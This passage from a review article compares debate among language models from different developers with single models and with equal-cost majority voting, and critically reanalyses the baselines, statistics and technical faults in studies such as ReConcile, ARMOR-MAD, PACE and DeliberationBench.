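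The rest may come from similar training data, the reason that Estornell and Liu gave for doubting mixed groups. This is plausible but still a conjecture, because none of the studies of shared mistakes compared models trained on more and less similar text. Another conjecture is that training on other models' outputs passes one model's mistakes to another developer's model. This might explain the strangest pair in the Helm data. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. An undisclosed common origin or an error in the leaderboard's records would also explain the match.

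Kim and colleagues point to research on models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Other researchers have translated one model's representations into another's, which suggests that separately trained models organize information in similar ways. This could explain why they make the same mistakes, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether pairs of models with more similar representations share more errors.

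## Experiments that compare mixed debate with a single model

Models from different developers share many mistakes but not all of them, so a mixed group often includes a member with the right answer. Several experiments have found that such groups beat single models. The size of the gain depends on whether the group is compared with its average member, its best member or a weaker model, and on whether the single model answers once or many times.

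### ChatGPT and Bard

In 2023, Du and colleagues tested debate between ChatGPT and Bard on 20 problems from GSM8K. When each model answered every problem once on its own, Bard solved 11 and ChatGPT solved 14. In debate, they solved 17.

The debate solved 17 of the 20 problems and ChatGPT alone solved 14, but a lead of three problems is weak evidence that debate helped. Even if the debate kept all 14 of ChatGPT's solutions, three gains and no losses would occur one time in eight if gains and losses were equally likely. Three copies of ChatGPT also reached 85% when they debated 100 problems from this test. The 20 problems may have been harder, since ChatGPT alone solved 70% of them and 77% of the 100, but the trial does not show that Bard helped more than a second ChatGPT would have.

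Du and colleagues printed one debate from this trial. Both models began with wrong answers, so a vote could not have found the right one. They were asked how long Carla needs to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute if, 40% of the way through, a restart takes 20 minutes and she has to begin again. ChatGPT correctly counted 40 minutes before the restart but added only the time for the remaining 120 GB. Bard worked out that the whole file takes 100 minutes, then abandoned that figure. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 to get 160 minutes, which is correct. ChatGPT might also have corrected its mistake by rereading its own work, and the trial had no control for that.

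### ReConcile

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *RECONCILE*, designed a more elaborate discussion for ChatGPT, Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2.

1. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The program groups matching answers and shows every model how many members gave each one, with their explanations and confidence.
3. The program adds examples of convincing arguments. For each member, the researchers found four questions that it first got wrong and then got right after reading an explanation written by a person. The other members see these examples, so that they can learn what kind of explanation changes that member's answer.
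4. The models answer again, for up to three rounds or until they all agree. The program then takes a vote weighted by confidence.

Language models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, so the program exaggerates differences in confidence when it weights the votes. A stated confidence of 1 counts as a full vote, 0.95 as 0.8 of a vote and 0.75 as 0.3. One member at 0.95 can outvote two members at 0.75, by 0.8 to 0.6.

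The table compares ReConcile with its main alternatives on 100 questions from each of five tests. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, AQuA has algebra problems, and Date Understanding involves working out dates. Claude 2 was the best individual model in the group on all five. Figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over repeated runs.

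| Test | ReConcile | Claude 2, one answer | Claude 2 with eight worked examples | Vote over nine ChatGPT answers | Best same-model debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| AQuA | 66.0 | 60.3 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| Date Understanding | 86.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 70.3 | 75.3 |

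Chen and colleagues report that ReConcile's largest gain was 11.4 points, on Date Understanding, over a debate among three copies of Claude 2. That debate scored below a single Claude 2 answer, and ReConcile's gain over its best member alone was 8.0 points. Gains like these probably don't come from chance in the choice of questions, because ReConcile still led Claude 2 on the full test sets, by 6.6 points on Date Understanding and 5.7 on StrategyQA.

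But they ran the vote over many answers only with ChatGPT, which was weaker than Claude 2 on every test. Voting raised ChatGPT's score by 2.6 points (on Date Understanding) to 18.0 points (on AQuA). With the same gains, Claude 2 would have beaten ReConcile on three of the five tests. Stronger models usually gain less from voting, so this estimate may be too high, but it shows that running the vote with Claude 2 could have changed the result.

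StrategyQA provides the best evidence that the discussion itself helped. A weighted vote on the members' first answers scored 74.3%, hardly more than Claude 2 alone. With the same members and questions, the score rose to 77.0% after one round of discussion and 79.0% after two. Much of this gain seems to depend on the convincing human explanations, since the group finished at 74.5% without them and at 75.0% with explanations chosen at random. Such explanations are not always necessary, because ReConcile also did well on Date Understanding, which came with none.

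The mixed groups also agreed more fully than the same-model groups, although they disagreed more at first. Chen and colleagues report that ReConcile reached consensus on every StrategyQA question by the third round, while 13% of the questions in the ordinary debates remained in dispute after four rounds. Their accuracy figures appear to conflict with this. Members who agree on every question must have the same score as their vote, but after the third round the three members scored 77.0%, 76.7% and 77.0%, and their vote scored 78.7%. The consensus and accuracy results could both be correct if the models kept answering after they had agreed and some of them then changed their answers.

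Chen and colleagues tested how much the different models contributed by replacing all three with copies of ChatGPT. Accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 79.0% to 72.2%, a larger loss than from removing any other part of the procedure, and they concluded that diversity matters most. But ChatGPT was also the weakest model on its own, at 67.3%, compared with 69.3% for Bard and 73.7% for Claude 2, so the replacement made the group less capable as well as less diverse. Three copies of Claude 2 following the same procedure would have been a better test. Chen and colleagues also found that explanations from different models were less similar in meaning than explanations from copies of ChatGPT. This only weakly supports their conclusion, because Tieman and Markou later found almost no relation between similarity of meaning and shared mistakes.

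Results for a version of the group that included GPT-4 come closer to the right comparison. This group scored 87.7% on StrategyQA, 12.1 points above a single GPT-4 answer. Three copies of GPT-4 in an ordinary debate scored 83.7%, so they achieved about two thirds of the gain without any other model. The remaining 4.0 points reflect the combined effects of mixing models, confidence weighting and convincing examples. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a group of GPT-4, Claude 2 and a specialized mathematics model scored 58.3%, compared with 50.5% for the specialized model, which was the best of the three alone.

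Later researchers disagree about how useful stated confidence is. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary debate lacks both variety in the first answers and calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often a model is right. In *WISE*, Cherian, Doyle and colleagues (2025) object that models which interpret images are often very confident even when they invent things, and that a model may be good at solving problems but poor at criticizing solutions. In their design for questions about images, some models therefore propose solutions while others grade and criticize them. They report gains of 2–7% over earlier debate designs and ways of combining answers. Because that figure compares group procedures with each other, a user can't judge from it whether to prefer a group to its best member.

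### Pairs of models judging etiquette

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested mixed pairs on about 2,600 stories about social behavior in 75 countries. The models were given the relevant rule of etiquette and decided whether the behavior followed the rule, broke it or did neither. Even without debate, supplying the rule raised the average accuracy of a single answer from 49% to 67%, so the task mostly tests whether a model can apply a rule rather than whether it knows one.

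The researchers tested all 21 possible pairs of seven models, each from a different developer and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both models in a pair gave an answer, exchanged written feedback on each other's answers once, and answered again. If their final answers differed, a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, read the discussion and decided.

Ki and colleagues report that in 19 of the 21 pairs, both models were more accurate in debate than when answering alone, with an average relative improvement of 7.05%. Average accuracy rose by about 4.7 percentage points, from 66.9% to 71.7%. The clearest failure was Yi-1.5, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, whose accuracy fell from 70.7% to 54.8% when it debated Aya 23, from the Canadian company Cohere.

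When each model wrote a rationale for its own first answer and then answered again without a partner, the average was 68.9%. Reconsidering alone therefore accounts for about 1.9 points of the 4.7-point average gain from debate, which leaves about 2.8 points for the exchange between models. Ki and colleagues state that both models did better in debate than by reconsidering alone in nine of the 21 pairs, but their published scores show this in 14.

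Some pairs did far better than the average. SeaLLM-3, a model for Southeast Asian languages, scored 68.1% with one answer, 69.3% when it reconsidered alone, and 79.5% after an exchange with EXAONE-3, a model from the South Korean company LG. EXAONE-3 scored 63.5% alone, so SeaLLM-3 did not simply copy a better model. EXAONE-3 reached only 64.9% after the exchange, and a user without an answer key would have had to know which of the two to trust.

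After the larger model judged the remaining disagreements, the pairs averaged 76.3%. The judge scored 79.2% when it answered the questions alone, and only two of the 21 judged debates beat that score, both with 79.7%. Ki and colleagues emphasize that small models can approach the accuracy of a much larger one through judged debate, but a user who can run the larger model would, on average, get more accurate answers by asking it directly.

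Ki and colleagues also report that the share of stories on which both models in a pair were right rose from 29.5% to 63.7% during the debate. The starting figure does not match their other results. Across the same pairs, both models were right on 52% of stories when they answered without debate. This figure is calculated from each model's accuracy and the share of stories on which at least one was right. The debates must therefore have begun with worse answers than the models gave in the single-answer test, perhaps because the prompts differed. Part of the rise would then be a recovery from those worse initial answers.

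### Debating only when the first answers differ

In *ARMOR-MAD*, Niu and Zhang (2026) tried to avoid debates when there was little to correct. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-plus first answer separately. If they agree, the program accepts their answer. If not, they debate for up to three rounds, stopping as soon as all three agree. In the final count, a response carries less weight if its wording differs from the others', and none if the difference is large. Niu and Zhang acknowledge that this can exclude a correct response when only one model gives it.

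They tested the method on 200 questions from each of four collections: GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with more options per question), and Level 5 of MATH, its hardest problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last three columns use the same three models.

| Test | GPT-4o mini, one answer | Vote on first answers | Debate on every question | ARMOR-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
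| MATH Level 5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 63.5 | 65.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.5 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| MMLU | 82.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 96.5 |

The comparison with a single model is the least informative because Niu and Zhang report single answers only from GPT-4o mini, not from DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen-plus. Their vote over several answers from one model also used GPT-4o mini. If DeepSeek-V3 alone scores 80% on the MMLU-Pro questions, nearly all of the 20-point gain over GPT-4o mini comes from including a better model.

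The vote on first answers is a fairer baseline. Ordinary debate beat it by 13 points on MATH and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, but lost by 3 points on MMLU and 4 on GSM8K. The more accurate the first vote, the worse debate did by comparison. This fits the threshold that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derived, above which a round of debate does more harm than good. However, the two losses amount to six and eight questions out of 200, which could easily be chance.

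ARMOR-MAD kept the gains and avoided the losses by debating only disputed questions. If the vote used the same first answers as the debate, the published percentages imply that the vote was right on 70 of the 166 disputed MATH questions and the debate on 100. The implied counts for the vote and the debate were 65 and 85 of 119 on MMLU-Pro, 32 and 37 of 50 on MMLU, and 8 and 15 of 21 on GSM8K. The MMLU and GSM8K gains are based on few questions.

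These counts also help to settle an ambiguity in the method. Niu and Zhang say that two matching answers out of three are enough to skip the debate, but they set the threshold at 0.67. Because that is slightly more than two thirds, a program that applied it literally would skip the debate only when all three answers matched. The results fit the literal threshold. If two matching answers had been enough, all three models would have given different answers to every disputed question, and a vote could hardly have been right on 32 of the 50 in MMLU.

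Unanimous first answers were right 91.2% of the time on MATH and 95.3% to 99.4% of the time on the other tests. Initial agreement was therefore a good reason to stop without a debate, as it was for the panel of judges that Shang and colleagues studied.

The large gain on MATH still has more than one possible cause. Niu and Zhang limited every response to 1,024 tokens, which may be too few for a hard competition problem. A model that reached the limit in its first answer could try again in the debate and build on the others' partial solutions, while the vote used only the first answers. ARMOR-MAD also used far more computation, averaging 23,070 tokens per MATH question, whereas the three first answers could contain at most 3,072 generated tokens. Part of the gain may therefore come from working longer on the problem, which a single model could also do.

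Technical faults may explain some of the other scores. Copies of GPT-4o mini scored 64.5% on GSM8K in an ordinary debate, although one copy answering once scored 92.0%. Niu and Zhang attribute this to copies reinforcing their shared errors. Yet copies of the same model with different instructions on how to reason scored 95.5%, and it is hard to see why shared errors would do so much damage in only one of the two debates. Missing or badly formatted final answers would be a simpler explanation, and Niu and Zhang found that loose formatting alone reduced ARMOR-MAD's own GSM8K score from 96.5% to 89.5%. If such failures also affected the mixed debates on every question, they account for part of ARMOR-MAD's lead over those debates.

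### Copies of the best member as a rival

ReConcile and ARMOR-MAD both beat a vote on the same members' first answers, and the etiquette pairs did somewhat better than members that reconsidered alone. Neither comparison shows whether a user should mix developers at all, because a user who can run three models could instead run the best one three times.

For that decision, mixed debate is best compared with a group of copies of its strongest member following the same procedure. Du and colleagues report a similar comparison, but on different problems. ReConcile and ARMOR-MAD used copies of ChatGPT and GPT-4o mini, and the main results for the etiquette pairs include no same-model pairs. Estornell and Liu made the direct comparison, and the copies of the better model won every time. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* also describes debates among models of unequal ability that lost accuracy even when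 the stronger models were in the majority.

These findings don't directly contradict ReConcile. Estornell and Liu used ordinary debate, without confidence weights or human explanations, and the models they paired may have been more unequal. A weak model can mislead a strong one in ordinary debate, and a weighted vote may limit this effect. Testing this would require running ReConcile with three copies of Claude 2, or three copies of the strongest current model.

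## Experiments that compare mixed debate with voting at equal cost

ReConcile and ARMOR-MAD beat votes that used only three answers, the first from each model, so the debates had more attempts at each question. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate and voting using nine answers each from the same three models, and the vote was slightly more accurate.

### Eighty mixed teams

The experiment used 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from eleven developers, with between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues chose the mixed teams from the 19 models available at the time. They sorted these models by their accuracy when answering alone into strong (at least 85%), middle (60–85%) and weak (below 60%), then formed 80 teams of three that covered all ten combinations of these tiers. No team had two models of the same generation from one developer, but a team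 could include both Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, so some teams may have had models from only two developers.

Each team answered 100 arithmetic problems and 100 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The debate ran for three rounds and followed the standard protocol of Du and colleagues. In the control, each of the three models answered every question three times independently, and the program took the most frequent of the nine answers.

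Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). Debate won 83 of the 320 comparisons (80 teams on four tasks). The median difference was exactly zero, so the two methods must have tied in at least 78. On a second set of problems, debate lost by 0.93 points (0.44 to 1.45).

Ferreira and colleagues also tested teams of two and four different models. The two-model teams had three members and the four-model teams had five, so each team included one model twice. The control for the four-model teams was a vote over fifteen answers.

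| Team | Number of teams | Debate (%) | Vote (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 80 | 88.4 | 89.4 | −1.04 (−1.61 to −0.52) |
| Two models, stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.68 (−5.33 to −0.65) |
| Two models, weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8 | 81.4 | −1.63 (−4.62 to +1.02) |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9 | 91.8 | +0.04 (−0.39 to +0.50) |
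| Four models, weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5 | 90.0 | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.41) |

Compared with voting, debate did worst in the teams with the fewest different models and tied in those with the most. But the four-model teams also had more members and higher accuracy, so the number of different models may not be the reason. Debate clearly beat the vote in only one of the 20 combinations of team type and task. On MMLU, it scored 2.80 points higher than the vote (0.9 to 4.6) in four-model teams with the weakest model entered twice. The weakest model casts six of these teams' fifteen votes in the control, but in a debate its two copies can adopt a better member's answer. With 20 comparisons, one such result could be luck.

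The strength of the members also mattered. Among the three-model teams, debate scored 2.87 points lower than voting when one member was of middle strength and two were weak. When all three were strong, debate scored 0.44 points higher, 93.7% to 93.2%. This lead was small, but it was debate's only clear lead in the ten combinations, and the all-strong team is the closest to one that someone would choose to run.

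All 80 teams answered the same problems, and the intervals measure only variation between teams, not the uncertainty from having just 100 problems per task. The second problem set is therefore better evidence of a real deficit than the narrow interval is.

The deficit may look larger than it is because the debating models ran at different temperatures, while the control used one temperature throughout. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. In a separate test with copies of single models, Ferreira and colleagues found that using different temperatures changed a vote's accuracy by at most 0.41 points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Even an effect of that size would account for less than half of the deficit.

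### Debate corrects errors, but so do more votes

The transcripts show that the models did correct one another. Across the study, they changed wrong answers to right ones nearly twice as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones. When the majority's first answer was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time and same-model teams 42.9% of the time.

Debate can correct more answers than it spoils and still be less accurate than a larger vote, because extra votes also correct errors. Suppose three models are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions, and all their answers are independent. A majority vote over three answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote over nine is right 73.3% of the time. A debate that raised accuracy from 64.8% to 70% would have corrected more answers than it spoiled, but it would still be less accurate than the nine-answer vote.

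Mixed teams also had an easier task than the same-model teams. A question on which two weak models outvote a strong one may be easy for the strong model, and the others can read its answer. When copies of one model reach a wrong majority, the question is usually hard for all of them. The higher rate for mixed teams still favors exchange, since a vote on the first answers cannot select a correct answer held by a minority.

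The 63.7% rate covers only majorities that began wrong. To measure the overall gain, Ferreira and colleagues ran ten of the mixed teams for one to five rounds. A vote on the first answers was right 84.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87.2% after one exchange and then barely changed (87.4%, 87.5% and 87.0%). Overturning 63.7% of the wrong first results would have added almost 10 points, but the teams gained less than 3. Either they also overturned many correct majorities, or the 63.7% excludes some wrong results, such as questions on which all three members disagreed.

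Nearly half of the gain from the first exchange came from arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 93.5% to 98.3%. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.0% and then fell to 78.6% by the fifth round. The all-weak team gained most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but lost some of that gain in later rounds.

Because the third round added almost nothing, a two-round debate would compete better with voting. It produces six answers, so the matching control would be a vote over six, which is probably a little less accurate than a vote over nine. Ferreira and colleagues did not run this comparison for their mixed teams. But their control matches only the number of answers, and their same-model debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, enough for about 31 independent answers.

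A vote can also give better models more weight. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's accuracy on the task, the vote's lead over the three-model debates grew from 1.04 to 1.35 points. The lead was also 1.35 points on the second problem set, where they used the weights from the first. They did not apply the weights to the debates' final answers, so part of the extra lead may come from knowing which models are more accurate.

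Weighting can also go wrong. A standard formula for two-option questions gives a model that is right with probability p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). This is negative for a model that is right 40% of the time, so its vote counts against the answer it gives. On a five-option question, such a model is twice as accurate as guessing and deserves a positive weight. For K options, the formula becomes

log(p(K − 1)/(1 − p))

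which gives this model a weight of about 0.98. With the two-option formula, the vote lost its lead over debate. With the corrected one, it led by 1.11 points.

### What mixing the models contributed

On the knowledge tests, debate in mixed teams of weak and middle-strength models beat the team's best member alone by at least 10 points in 19 cases. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points on average, while the nine-answer vote gained 16.4. The comparison should have favored debate, because Ferreira and colleagues picked the cases in which debate had done well. They conclude that the benefit comes from the choice of models and does not require discussion.

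But the best member gave only a single answer, and many weak models score much higher with a vote over several of their own answers. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored 26% on CommonsenseQA with a single answer and 69% with a vote over nine. A better test of mixing compares nine answers from three models with nine answers from one model.

The scores for individual models allow a rough version of this comparison. The table shows averages over the four tasks, in percent, with models grouped into tiers by their published scores. The first two columns are calculated from votes among nine answers from the same model, and the last two are results for teams drawn from a single tier.

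| Tier | Average model voting with itself | Best model voting with itself | Mixed vote | Mixed debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (8 models) | 91.0 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.7 |
| Middle (7 models) | 85.3 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 87.0 |
| Weak (4 models) | 63.3 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 75.6 |

Mixed votes clearly beat the average model in every tier, but the best model only in the weak tier. The best strong model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, scored 93.0% alone, almost as much as the mixed vote did with nine times as many answers. It did even better in a debate among three copies of itself, scoring 94.5%.

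The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixed teams because the best model was identified only after the results were known, and many teams did not include it. Mixing several models may be reasonable when it isn't clear in advance which is best, but otherwise there is little to gain from mixing strong models on these tests, with or without debate.

### Technical limits that looked like results

In a separate comparison, Ferreira and colleagues tested debates among three, five and seven copies of the same model against votes over the same number of answers. Debate trailed by 1.84 points on average, but this overstates its disadvantage. Most of the deficit came from five models whose very long chains of reasoning overflowed context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and left final answers empty.

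The deficit shrank to 0.30 points when the researchers left out the affected results, and to 0.06 points when they reran those debates with windows of about 131,000 tokens. The difference for a single model could be much larger. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, debate among copies of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 24% with the small window and 82% with the large one.

A second fault, which favored debate, was that the software gave some reasoning models 4,096 tokens to think instead of the intended 40,960 because it did not recognize their names. Independent answers often ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, while debating models could finish by building on what the others had written. With this fault, debate scored 3.2 points higher than the vote on GPQA Diamond across the 23 models, though the difference was not statistically significant. With the full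 allowance, the vote scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%.

Some of the remaining scores may have similar problems. On MMLU-Pro, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 72% alone but 61% when nine of its answers were put to a vote. Voting is unlikely to cause such a drop. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 78% alone but 53% in debate. Voting's average two-point lead on MMLU-Pro is therefore not very reliable.

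Ferreira and colleagues describe corrections only for the same-model runs, so the mixed teams may also have lost some answers to overflow. Overflow probably doesn't explain most of their deficit, because both Qwen3.5 models in the mixed pool belong to the strong tier, and all-strong teams did best against the vote. The other two members can also settle a question when one member's answer is missing.

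The choice of models and tests is a more basic limit. Ferreira and colleagues used small models because the strongest ones get nearly everything right on these tasks, which leaves little for debate to correct. The strongest models still make mistakes on harder questions, and a group of them may argue better than a group of small ones. The small lead of the all-strong teams is consistent with that, but those teams already scored over 93% on the tests used.

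### An audit of nine studies

The choice of baseline also changes the results of earlier research. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected the published scores of 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. Five of the studies compared the same systems with both a single answer and several independent answers from one model, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the independent answers.

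Only 15 of the 53 leads had originally been larger than chance could easily explain. The other 70 leads survived the stronger baseline, but this does not prove that communication caused them, because many of the baselines used fewer tokens than the systems they were compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore credits communication with a gain only if the system beats a baseline that had at least as many resources. If a baseline with no more resources does at least as well as the system, communication brought no gain over what the same resources could achieve without it. Of the 516 configurations, 356 failed to beat a baseline with no more resources, 51 passed the test for a gain, and 109 remained undecided.

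Choi and colleagues' results illustrate the rule. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated their averages over 14 combinations of model and test as 0.670 for a single answer, 0.715 for a two-round debate among five members and 0.747 for a vote over five answers. Debate therefore scored 4.5 points above the single answer but 3.2 points below the vote. The vote used the debaters' own first answers, so on average the group would have scored higher by voting without the discussion. Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations, but these count as undecided because the vote used fewer resources.

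In the audit, multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget. This average is not an estimate for the whole field, because six of the nine studies set out to test multi-agent systems skeptically, and one of those six, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), supplies 140 of the 318 pairs. The only study whose average favored multi-agent systems, by Wunderlich and colleagues, reports that debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro with comparable computation. It compares the methods using curves of accuracy against cost and does not match cost question by question.

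Very little of this evidence concerns mixed groups. The audit's main results combine mixed and same-model groups, and include systems other than debate. Choi and colleagues used copies of one model, so their averages cannot show how adding a second developer's model would have changed the results.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a small test of mixed voting without debate. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered 250 MMLU-Pro questions three times. The correlation between right answers was 0.175 lower across the two models than within one model, so their errors differed more. Yet a mixed vote was only 0.3 points more accurate than a vote by one model, with an interval from −2.0 to +2.5.

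### How many answers a debate is worth

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi converts the cost of reading into an equivalent number of answers. Suppose K members debate for T rounds, and in every round after the first, each reads the K − 1 answers the others have just written. If r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes itself, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. The first term counts the answers and the second the reading. With three members, three rounds and r = 0.8, the total is 18.6. A nine-answer vote then uses about half as many tokens as the debate. The cost is higher still if members reread the whole transcript in every round.

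Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted tokens this way in a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. After three rounds, the debate answered 56.7% correctly and had used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. A vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. Debate's score minus the vote's was −1.5 points before rounding, with an interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so debate may still have a modest advantage. A vote on the debaters' first answers would have scored 0.8 points lower than the full debate and used 78% fewer tokens.

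In another condition, the program replaced every message from another member with text of the same length about a different question. These debates scored 55.0%. Debates with the real messages produced only about four more right answers out of 250, which suggests that most of the members' gain from later rounds came from trying again.

The real debate did have a large effect on agreement. After debating, all five copies gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered independently.

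### Choosing the best of five responses

A program can't count votes among written explanations because no two match, but one model can pick the best response. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared this method with three forms of deliberation on 270 questions about facts, reasoning and specialist subjects, with three runs of each. Five small models from five developers wrote the responses: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. The table gives the share of questions that each method won.

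| Method | How it chooses a response | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single response | GPT-4o reads all five and picks one | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Blind ranking | GPT-4o mini ranks the five without knowing who wrote them | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Rubric | A model scores each response on several criteria | 0.6% | 8,346 |
| Debate | Each response gets a defender, and GPT-4o picks a winner after the arguments | 13.8% | 15,884 |

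The best single response won six times as often as the debate and used 40% as many tokens. Kaushal and Singh found no advantage for deliberation on hard questions or on those where the models disagreed most. They suggest that intermediate steps lose information and that debate may reward persuasive responses over accurate ones.

The size of this gap is hard to interpret because GPT-4o picked the best single response and then judged which method had won. Having already preferred that response to four others, it would probably prefer it again. GPT-4o also picked the debate's winner, but only after reading arguments that were absent from the final comparison. The result therefore partly measures whether GPT-4o agrees with its own earlier choice. Kaushal and Singh report no accuracy scores, although every question has a researched reference answer.

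They repeated the judging with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4% of comparisons overall and on 78.1% of the comparisons that the best single response had won. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to GPT-4o as a judge, although Claude 3.5 Haiku had written one of the five responses to each question.

The win rates also don't match the description of the test. Kaushal and Singh say that the judge compared the best single response separately with each of the three forms of deliberation, which should give the single response three win rates. Instead, the four published rates add up to about 100%, as they would if the judge had picked one winner per question from all four methods. It is also unclear how they counted ties, which would occur whenever two methods chose the same response.

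The debaters in this experiment competed before a judge, so the results are weak evidence about debate among peers. They are more useful for showing that any group with a strong model as its final judge should also be compared with that judge choosing among the first responses. The five writers, like the teams that Ferreira and colleagues tested, were well below the frontier, so neither experiment settles how a debate among the strongest models would compare with a vote of equal cost.

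## Experiments on numerical estimates and forecasts

In the experiments described so far, each answer was either right or wrong. An estimate or forecast can also be nearly right, so discussion can improve it without changing any member's basic view. In two studies of estimates and forecasts, discussion made mixed groups more accurate but not groups of copies of one model. Both studies compared the result of the discussion with a median or average of the members' first answers. In the second study, the best member alone often did better than the group.

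### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 or −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Lower is better on both measures. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (2024) associates with an uninformed forecast, and a log loss of 0.69.

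The Brier score and log loss both reward honest forecasts. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.18 for a forecast of 95%. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a model gives an event a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log loss, which has no maximum, is 4.61. Marking forecasts only as right or wrong would ignore confidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 55% and 95% amount to the same yes-or-no prediction.

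Averaging several models' forecasts gives a lower Brier score than the models get on average, even without discussion. Suppose three models give an event chances of 90%, 70% and 50%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference equals the variance of the three forecasts, so it grows with disagreement. A discussion that only moved the forecasts toward their average would improve the models' average score but not the score of their combined forecast. To show that discussion helps, researchers have to compare the group's final answer with the combined first answers.

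The gain from averaging can be small. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged seven models' forecasts of 104 football matches and improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, or about 1%, because the forecasts largely overlapped.

### One exchange about 202 questions

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. One question asked whether new claims for US unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a particular week of June 2025. The outcomes were already available, but the models' training data ended before Metaculus published the questions.

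The three members of each group first made separate forecasts, then read one another's forecasts and reasons and updated their own once. The group's forecast at each stage was the median of its members' forecasts. Schneider and Schramm also used Gemini to condense comments by Metaculus users into three pieces of background information per question. In some groups every member received all three, and in others each member received a different one. The table gives the average log loss. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if discussion had no effect on average.

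| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same-model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same-model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

A fall in log loss from 0.501 to 0.481 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm call the improvement marginal but potentially meaningful.

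The improvement is also uncertain. Running four tests makes at least one false positive more likely than running one. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125. The best result has a p-value of 0.017, or 0.014 with Brier scores, and both are above that threshold. Schneider and Schramm state that they did not adjust for multiple tests. They also calculate that, with 202 questions, they had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.023 in mixed groups with shared information and 0.047 in those with divided information. Both observed improvements were smaller.

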